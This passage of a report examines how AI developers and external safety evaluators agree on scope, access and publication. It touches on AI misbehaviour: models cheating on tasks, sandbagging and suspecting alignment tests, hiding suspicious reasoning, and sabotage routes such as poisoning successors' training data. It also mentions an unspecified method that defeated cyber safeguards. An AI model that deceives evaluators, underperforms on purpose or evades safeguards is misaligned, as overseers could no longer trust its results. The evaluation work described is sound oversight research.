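Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated could underestimate the model, which might have been able to complete the task honestly. The evaluator could test this by closing the loophole and running the task again, if the plan reserved time for that. Readers may also care about the cheating itself, since a model that ignores the intent of its instructions could cause trouble in real use. The plan should therefore specify which figure will be used for the decision and require the evaluator to publish the others, along with the number of runs in which the model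 cheated.

### Registering a test before the model exists

Preregistration is hard to trust when anyone can run the study in an afternoon. A researcher who uses a public AI model to classify documents can try 50 prompts, find one that gives the desired answer, and register it that evening as the plan. The date on the registration would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that the researcher chose the prompt before seeing the results.

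*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop a method on existing models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the real test on the first eligible model to come out. Because that model does not exist yet when the method is registered, researchers cannot tune their prompts to it.

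To test this, they chose two tasks where they knew there was no effect to find. In the first, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and almost certainly none were. In the second, it compared what each of 100 people ate on two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. It should have chosen the second day about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings, and counted a combination as misleading if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

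The team tried the combinations on 14 existing models and registered the plan on 25 March 2026. Six days later xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Six of the seven combinations that had misled the previous model, GPT-5.4, failed to mislead Grok. The team also tested five later models as a follow-up. Across all 20 models, a combination that misled one model failed to mislead the next in 17 of 23 cases in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diet task, or about 73% overall.

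The confirmatory result, six out of seven, is encouraging, but the sample is small. The true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%, and that range should be wider because all seven cases involve the same two models.

The carry-over figures are also hard to interpret. In the diet task, 73% of the misleading combinations failed to carry over to the next model. By a count from the study's results, about 24% of all usable combinations in that task were misleading, so about 76% would fail to carry over even if there were no connection between what misled one model and what misled the next. Many of the misleading results may have been noise, since a model guessing at random has about a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times in 100. In the review task, 12% of combinations were misleading but 26% of those carried over, so some prompts probably do bias successive models in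 the same direction.

The case for committing in advance still holds, because commitment also stops researchers from picking out noise. Five of the 22 pairings of task and settings misled Grok, including at least one in each task. A researcher free to search would therefore have found a false result on either task, whereas one who had committed to a combination that worked on GPT-5.4 would have done so in one case out of seven. Thomas and colleagues make a similar point about waiting for a better model, since at least one combination could still mislead four of the six later models.

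The study also deviated slightly from its own plan. GPT-5.4 came out shortly before the registration, and the plan did not list it among the earlier models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this and consider it irrelevant to the confirmatory test, but the seven misleading combinations come from that model. The next most recent model, GPT-5.3, had five, and none of them misled Grok, so the deviation did not make the result look better. Readers can check this only because the team published both the plan and the full results.

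An external safety evaluator usually cannot wait for whichever model appears next, because the developer wants a particular one tested. But the evaluator can develop the tests on an older model and register them before getting access to the new one. A prompt suited to the old model may not bring out the new one's abilities, however, and NAAIMES warns that a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do. The evaluator could therefore run the registered tests unchanged first, then spend a fixed budget on elicitation for the new model and report the two sets of results separately.

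### Plans that date, leak or miss the main finding

AI testing changes quickly, which is a good reason not to write one permanent plan. A plan written for a model that only answers questions would be a poor guide to testing one that uses software for hours. But the plan for an evaluation that lasts a few weeks only has to stay relevant for those weeks. Evaluators who want to compare models over several years can update their method openly. When METR expanded its task set and moved to different testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup, so that readers would not mistake the new method's effects for progress in the models.

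Leaks are a more serious problem, and another reason to keep test questions secret. If an evaluator publishes the questions, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model could then score well from memory. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see.

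An evaluator can keep a plan secret and still let others verify its date. The evaluator puts the file through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters, and publishes only the string. Changing even a comma in the plan would produce a different string. When the evaluator later releases the plan, or shows it to a regulator, anyone with the file can repeat the calculation and confirm that the plan has not changed since the string was published.

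The string does not prove that this was the only plan, because an evaluator could seal ten and reveal the one that turned out well. Thomas and colleagues discuss the same weakness in private registrations, and note that one registry blocks near-duplicates while another makes every plan public after a set period. Sealed plans for AI evaluations need a similar safeguard, such as an outside body that knows how many plans the evaluator has lodged. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for dangerous details in reports. The developer would give these details to an independent body, which would then publish a statement about them.

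A plan can also miss the most important finding if nobody expected it. OpenAI says specialists at the AI Security Institute found a single method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, and built their own harness to apply it more effectively. Few plans could have specified that attack in advance, and an evaluator who kept strictly to a list of prompts might have missed it.

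Carro and colleagues reply that a plan still allows exploration and shows readers which work was exploratory. The agreement can reserve part of the testing period, perhaps a third, for open-ended work, which the evaluator can then report under a separate heading. The plan can set the time and money for this work while leaving the testers free to decide what to do. It should also protect that time, since testers who fall behind on the planned tests will be tempted to use it to catch up.

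The separate part must also be able to change how readers interpret the planned results. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it believed that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those runs, and in none of the comparison runs, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in records of the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment. The scores alone would have reassured readers more than the evidence justified, so the summary should report such a finding beside the planned result rather than leave it in an appendix.

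## Agreements between AI developers and external evaluators

An outside evaluator that discovers a danger in an unreleased AI model can usually publish the finding only if its contract with the developer allows it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and can use their results in research and publications if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information, and has OpenAI's prior written approval.

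Confidential information includes any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, that model's outputs, and anything the evaluator produced by using it. An evaluator that found a serious danger in a model OpenAI then shelved would therefore still need permission to publish the finding, while results showing a minor flaw in a released model would no longer be confidential for this reason. Another excerpt lifts most confidentiality obligations after two years, but not those covering trade secrets.

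The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator who was promised fifteen days of access but received only six might need OpenAI's consent to tell readers about the shortfall.

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research have both published reports after such a review. But the publication clause does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds. It also sets no deadline for a reply, so OpenAI could hold up a report by not answering.

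By default, OpenAI gives external evaluators models that are ready for the public, but it gives deeper access when it considers this necessary. For GPT-5, specialists in cybersecurity and biology tested versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay every evaluator, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results.

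OpenAI also described an external review of its methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. It published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers could therefore compare what the reviewers asked for with what OpenAI accepted, which is rarely possible when the scope is negotiated.

### What the industry and the evaluators asked for

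The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how a group of leading AI developers use outside evaluators. An evaluator may confirm the developer's own work, test the same safety claim by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. An agreement should specify which of these the evaluator is doing, because a reader could easily mistake one for another. If a developer's biology test measures textbook knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, an evaluator who reruns the test will get the same reassuring score. An evaluator who reviews the method or designs a new test is more likely to notice the problem.

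The Forum considers reviews of methods most valuable early on, when the developer can still change the design, which is a good reason to bring in evaluators before testing starts. But it leaves the timing and depth of outside work to developers, who it says should choose whatever is "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The Forum presents its report as a description of current practice, not as a standard, so the report does not prohibit a developer from bringing in an evaluator three days before a release.

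The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has drawn up minimum operating conditions for outside testing. In September 2026 evaluators published a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Without protection from retaliation, evaluators who have a right to publish may not use it because they expect to lose all future access.

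### The promises of September 2026

The companies' promises followed the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by AI agents running on OpenAI's models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators and said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

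OpenAI gave more detail on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants outsiders to assess its "safety claims", which are specific statements about a model that can be tested against evidence. Each claim should specify the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity.

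Writing the scope as a set of claims is sensible because readers can see what each claim leaves out. For example, a claim that safeguards withstand attacks in English does not cover attacks in Hindi. But the developer writes the claims, so it can leave out awkward ones. OpenAI partly addressed this by saying that assessors' access should let them "identify risks we may have missed".

OpenAI also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Developers could ask for redactions and would have time to fix problems before publication. Time for repairs is reasonable when a report describes a way past a safeguard, because attackers could use it. However, a developer that never finishes the repair could delay the report indefinitely. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often avoid this by giving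 the company a fixed period, such as 90 days, and then publishing.

### October: the dispute over publication

In October Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Its sources, two people familiar with the talks, said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

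Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

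These replies are consistent with much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic's assurance did not cover new evaluators, and OpenAI could give up approval of the full text and still remove much of it.

The companies have good reasons for some secrecy. An embedded evaluator may learn about expensive training methods and then go to work for a competitor. Internal records can include customers' private data. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information even within the organisation.

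Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators were discussing two other protections. Company staff could watch embedded evaluators as they work, but employees may then speak less frankly. The companies could also bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because there are few qualified evaluators, this would make good ones harder to find, and it would prevent the same team from comparing two developers' practices.

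Confidentiality and disclosure are hardest to reconcile when the evidence for a finding is itself confidential. For example, OpenAI wants assessors to examine whether its training methods reward deception. An assessor who concludes that they do would have to describe the training to show why, and OpenAI would least like its competitors to read about that. The report could give the conclusion without the details, but readers would then have to trust the assessor. It is therefore more important that the assessor can say what the company removed and how much the conclusion depends on it.

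Evaluators may also hold back when no clause requires it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with companies affected the process. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and offered participants a "silent exit option", apparently so that a company could withdraw without public notice. It also admits that the report omits some supporting details without telling readers at the relevant point.

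Letting companies withdraw without public disclosure makes them more willing to join a voluntary pilot, and METR may have needed to offer this to get any of them to take part. But if a company could withdraw this way after seeing bad results, readers would see results only from the companies that stayed. An agreement could reduce this problem by allowing undisclosed withdrawal only until testing begins.

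### Anthropic's three tiers

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced its agreement with METR and a three-tier access system, according to another Reuters report, carried by NDTV.

Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public. METR, in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

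Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with them much as they would with colleagues who work on these risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could help the evaluators find problems that no document mentions. METR says its report will describe its scope, its access and other limitations.

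Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. Accounts of these limits differ. NDTV reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists them as material that Anthropic can have removed from a report. The difference matters because a document that METR can see but not publish can still change its conclusion, while nobody outside Anthropic can know whether a document METR never saw would have mattered.

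The tiers give a new evaluator a way to earn trust, but Anthropic decides who moves to a higher tier. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. SecureBio may be frank in that review, but an evaluator in its position has a reason to avoid a dispute over a critical paragraph. Anthropic could weaken that incentive by publishing its criteria for moving up a tier and letting someone else apply them.

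Even employee-level access does not ensure full coverage. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners, and argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services and he offered no figures, but his point about volume is plausible. It gives developers and evaluators a reason to agree on priorities in advance, so that the evaluators do not just read whatever arrives first.

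METR had asked for timely publication, but the reported terms do not include a date. According to its list of posts, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report. Without an agreed date, outsiders cannot tell whether these reviews were late.

### OpenAI's summer pilot and November terms

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published the results of a pilot at OpenAI that had ended on 11 August. CNA reports that each sent one researcher for about three weeks to test the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them, and the researchers' laptops could not leave the building.

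OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary 72 days after the work ended. The evaluators had agreed to this beforehand. They had also given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information, and could not independently disclose when it did so. They said they expected more openness in future. Such terms may have been worth accepting for a pilot, since the evaluators found flaws and OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards. But a reader of the summary could not know whether it omitted anything important.

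OpenAI's terms for later evaluators were more open. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November. Its protocols cover scope, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, talks with employees, and periods for publication and disclosure. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

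Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. It will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

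A more unusual rule covers what OpenAI's employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish such a statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo could check the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from publication of an employee's mistake or a rumour, but it may also prevent Apollo from publishing a true statement that has no written record.

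METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR's published proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

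Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organizations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce should also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire's agreement looks more like consultancy. Its researchers will study the internal workings of models during training and share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This work may well make the models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

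### Employee-like access without Slack

Critics immediately compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

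Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the evaluators' teams. It also reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Some of these limits are ordinary security measures. But "technical infeasibility" is a loose ground for refusal, because usually only the developer knows what is feasible.

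Three former OpenAI safety researchers also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week at the company he watched evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access. According to thezvi, the three lost their jobs, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. He argues that the dismissals, justified or not, could make current staff more cautious with evaluators.

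OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. OpenAI said in its announcement that the access would let evaluators "uncover failures we may not have anticipated" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

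The narrow scopes are partly defensible, since a team with six weeks can examine one set of tests properly but not a whole company. It is harder to defend that, according to thezvi, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI had said in September that outsiders should check whether its teams followed the conditions of their safety cases.

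Outsiders could spot this gap because OpenAI had published its priorities before it negotiated the agreements. They could also see that METR's scope had shrunk, because METR had published what it wanted. Each earlier document worked like published terms of reference, and critics needed only a day or two to compare it with the result. If the parties had published only the final agreements, the scopes would have seemed natural.

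### Which clauses protect coverage and which protect timing

| Agreement | Guards against partial coverage | Guards against late reporting | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Deeper access where OpenAI considers it necessary | One clause ends most confidentiality after two years | OpenAI must approve publication but has no deadline; the terms are secret |
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | Access to code, documents and some staff | None reported | Public summary only; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
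| Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio | A clearly defined topic | None reported | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly | No approval needed | No reported publication date |
| Anthropic with METR | Near-employee access; METR reports its limits and can challenge redactions | No approval needed | No reported publication date or remedy for late access |
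| OpenAI with Apollo | Reports list unanswered questions and can explain redactions | Four-month engagement; protocols include publication and disclosure periods | OpenAI approves staff contacts and can withhold information |
| OpenAI with METR, November 2026 | METR sets priorities within one training run | Protocols include publication and disclosure periods | Narrower than METR proposed; scope of the second assessment not settled |
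| OpenAI with Transluce | Transluce checks the coverage of OpenAI's own tests | Six-week engagement; same protocols | No public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | Access to models' internal workings | Goodfire publishes some findings as it goes | Work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Over the year, evaluators gained stronger rights to disclose what they could not examine or publish. The right to explain a redaction is especially valuable because evaluators can use it without revealing the developer's trade secrets. An evaluator might report that OpenAI removed two pages of evidence and that readers cannot check the conclusion about monitoring without them. A regulator or journalist would then know what to ask about.

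Provisions on timing are weaker. An evaluator that needs no approval can publish as soon as its report is ready, which removes one common cause of delay. But setting the length of an engagement does not set a publication date. Apollo could finish its four months on schedule and then spend another three settling redactions. The disclosure periods in OpenAI's protocols protect readers only if they limit how long OpenAI can delay a report, since a minimum waiting period would require a delay.

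METR's process for its *Frontier Risk Report* was better designed. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent participating companies a draft to notify them, not to ask for their approval. It corrected errors and added some information after they responded, but it could publish the report even if they didn't reply. An embedded evaluation that involves more confidential information might need a longer period. The agreement could allow ten working days for redaction requests, after which the evaluator would publish with any disputed passages blacked out and labelled as disputed.

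Late access is the other weak point. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, they planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI extended the work, but an evaluator with no right to an extension would have had to rely on the company's goodwill or publish on incomplete evidence.

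None of the reported terms starts the evaluation period when access works or gives the evaluator extra days after a delay. Developers would probably accept such a clause more readily for an embedded evaluation than for a pre-release test, because extending an embedded evaluation would not delay a product. At a minimum, the evaluator should have the right to publish a short log of when it requested and received each kind of access, which would rarely reveal anything confidential.

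### Terms that nobody has to bargain for

Evaluators have little power in these negotiations because the developer chooses them, and another evaluator may accept terms they refuse. Independent funding makes it easier to refuse. METR, for example, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can turn down a bad offer more easily than a small firm that needs the work. Any better terms METR negotiates for itself will not necessarily help other evaluators.

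Advocates of "frontier AI auditing" therefore want outsiders to check developers against common standards rather than a scope negotiated case by case. They propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. At present, "deep access" can mean something different in every announcement. Under the proposed levels, a developer could still choose a low one, but readers would know what it included and could compare companies.

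Supporters of this proposal also accept that many security details should stay secret, and that the public could not interpret some of them anyway. AI auditors, like financial auditors, would therefore see the secret material but publish only a conclusion, whose meaning the standard would define in advance.

A standard for AI audits could require every audit to cover certain categories of risk, give auditors a minimum working period and let them report what they did not see, while leaving the methods to them. Such a standard could work even though AI testing is young, because it would not include a fixed list of tests that would soon be out of date.

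Legislation can also replace some of this bargaining. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, so a developer covered by it cannot postpone outside scrutiny indefinitely. But an annual audit may do little for a particular release. If the auditor reports in January and the developer releases a new model in March, the public could use that model for ten months before the next report. A separate rule would have to link some testing to the release itself.

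Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify AI models. As an incentive, developers of certified models would gain a defence in some lawsuits over harm. The certifying body, rather than the developer, would decide the scope of the evaluation. But developers could choose which body to use, so the state would need to stop the bodies from competing for business by offering easier evaluations.

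The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also qualify for it by offering terms no good evaluator would accept, unless regulators examine those terms as well as the search.

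The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures. It does not specify the scope of evaluations, the access evaluators should get or when results should be published, so almost any outside assessment could qualify. In November, OpenAI cited the accord as a commitment that its new agreements support.

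## Case records of external AI safety evaluations

A contract sets out what evaluators may do, and their published reports describe how much of it they managed to do. Several evaluators of AI models have disclosed how much time they had, what they could not see and who checked their text. These records can explain how an omission or delay came about, but not how often this happens, because a developer can keep an unsuccessful evaluation private. They also can't be used to measure how much difference a prior agreement makes, because there is no matching set of AI evaluations done without one.

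### GPT-4 and GPT-5

METR's first work for AI developers had almost no safeguards against incomplete testing. Its staff, who were then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. They could not fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) or test the final version. OpenAI acknowledged both limits in its system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. It added that the final version had improvements, such as handling longer texts, that were relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses.

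METR later asked people not to call this work an audit. The confidentiality agreement gave METR no right to share its findings outside OpenAI. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the release, so OpenAI could have ignored them without breaking any promise. OpenAI chose to disclose that METR never tested the final model.

On 1 August 2025, METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5, and it published a full report on its own website that month. METR disclosed at the top of the full report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, which was not true of any other report on the site. Lucas Sato of METR then said that the report left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report, but that none of this affected the conclusions. Outsiders cannot check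 that claim, but they know what kinds of evidence were left out.

### When the developer writes the case

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote an argument that its deployed models were very unlikely to commit sabotage, and asked METR to review it. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's safety policy.

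METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines an argument that covered nine routes to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. The argument left out other dangers, including help for novices who want to make biological weapons. The reviewers agreed that low risk on all nine routes would mean low sabotage risk overall.

METR also asked for evidence beyond the draft. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on, including some about how Anthropic had trained the model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it down but still misbehave.

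Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for more detail, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had agreed only to comment on the draft, the first answer might well have stood. The right to ask follow-up questions probably improved coverage more than a longer list of topics would have.

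METR had less success verifying the answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses. Anthropic issued an internal call for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. If a quarter of the relevant staff knew of a problem, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would miss it 75% of the time, while five such interviews would miss it about 24% of the time. An agreement could set a minimum number of interviews and a date by which the developer must arrange them.

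The review took 69 days, from 20 August to 28 October. Anthropic had already deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, so no release depended on the result. This gave METR time for several rounds of questions, but the findings could influence only later decisions.

Anthropic checked the text before publication and changed nothing. METR understood that the company would look only for leaks of confidential information and would not seek to approve METR's conclusions, but this understanding was informal. A company under more pressure could have interpreted the same confidentiality agreement differently.

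Readers saw a case with fewer problems than the one METR first received. An earlier version of the review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had fixed some in the meantime. Fixing problems is a good use of a review, but anyone assessing the reliability of a developer's unassisted reasoning would need to see the case METR first received.

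METR handled this better in May 2026, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether a model could automate research and development. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the original. In the original, METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk. It criticised part of that evidence, an internal survey about use of the model, for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

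METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and after about three months of use, nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of them. The conclusion was probably right, but the evidence that persuaded METR was not available when Anthropic decided to release the model.

### One chapter of a risk report

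Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. Reviewers again took separate sections. SecureBio, which needs Anthropic's approval to publish, was still reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in mid-October.

The chapter shows what such a reviewer has to work with. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its own safeguards there, and describes the gap as the most serious matter in the report. SecureBio can ask how the gap arose and whether Anthropic has judged its importance correctly. Discovering a gap that Anthropic had not noticed or disclosed would be much harder, unless the agreement also gave SecureBio access to the underlying records.

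Dividing a report into chapters lets specialists examine what they know best, but they may miss risks that span more than one chapter. For example, if a model's misbehaviour made it easier for someone to get past the biological safeguards, the misbehaviour reviewer and the biological safeguards reviewer could each reasonably assume that the other would cover it. The developer could reduce this problem by giving every reviewer the others' terms of reference.

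METR's reviews of two other sections did not appear until October and November. By then, METR had already published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. *Updates*, METR's dated list of its publications, lists the summary under 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. Buyers of the new model had a summary at once, while readers of the August report waited for an outside opinion until the report was partly out of date. The comparison is not quite fair, since a short summary takes less work than a detailed review, but a release date also seems to make everyone hurry in a way that a risk report does not.

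### Commenting on the method first

The external review of gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model, covered how the company would test a version trained for harmful purposes. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Seven concerned elicitation and six were for additional tests, so 13 were about finding capabilities that the original design might have missed.

METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA, one of four biology tests. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three. A newer model's result on ProtocolQA could therefore decide whether OpenAI treated that model as highly dangerous, so a flaw in that test would matter more than flaws in the others. A commissioner and an evaluator with little time could likewise spend most of it on the measurement most likely to change the decision.

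A reviewer who doesn't run the tests can improve their design without learning whether the developer carried it out properly. In this case, METR examined documents and test records and made recommendations, but OpenAI ran the tests.

### Four days for Astra

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four business days, spread over six calendar days.

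If setup and writing up the findings took two days, the lost day cut testing time from three days to two. Evaluators can work at weekends, so having six calendar days may have made up for some of the lost time. The record does not show what the evaluators would have found with the extra day, or whether OpenAI was at fault.

The public knows about the shortfall because SecureBio completed a disclosure form covering the conditions of the evaluation and any conflicts of interest. The form is based on AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and even the agreed period was only a quarter of that. SecureBio applies principles that build on AEF-1 to every model assessment it conducts, but the standard did not prevent the shortfall because only the developer can grant more time.

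Other evaluators describe similar pressure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power and argued for laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Both men have an interest in stronger oversight, but a developer could easily contradict Kasten's figure with dates if it were wrong.

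In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) examined reports published by developers and evaluators and found that evaluators usually have days rather than weeks, with limited access to the model and limited information about it. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and, a few months later, about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under both the European Union's Code of Practice and AEF-1, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

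Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with basic prompts and existing tests, but usually can't design new methods, build software suited to the model or rerun tests that failed. A short evaluation can therefore produce false alarms as well as miss dangers, because evaluators have no time to check a surprising result.

The most awkward drawback of longer access is that an evaluator who starts 20 business days before release may be testing a model quite different from the released one, as METR was with GPT-4. The developer could avoid this by finishing the model a month before release, but competition makes that delay expensive. A cheaper option would be to let evaluators prepare on an early version and guarantee them a shorter period with the final one.

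Charnock and colleagues also point out that the Code's phrase "appropriate access" can mean almost anything. They propose three levels of access that a contract could name.

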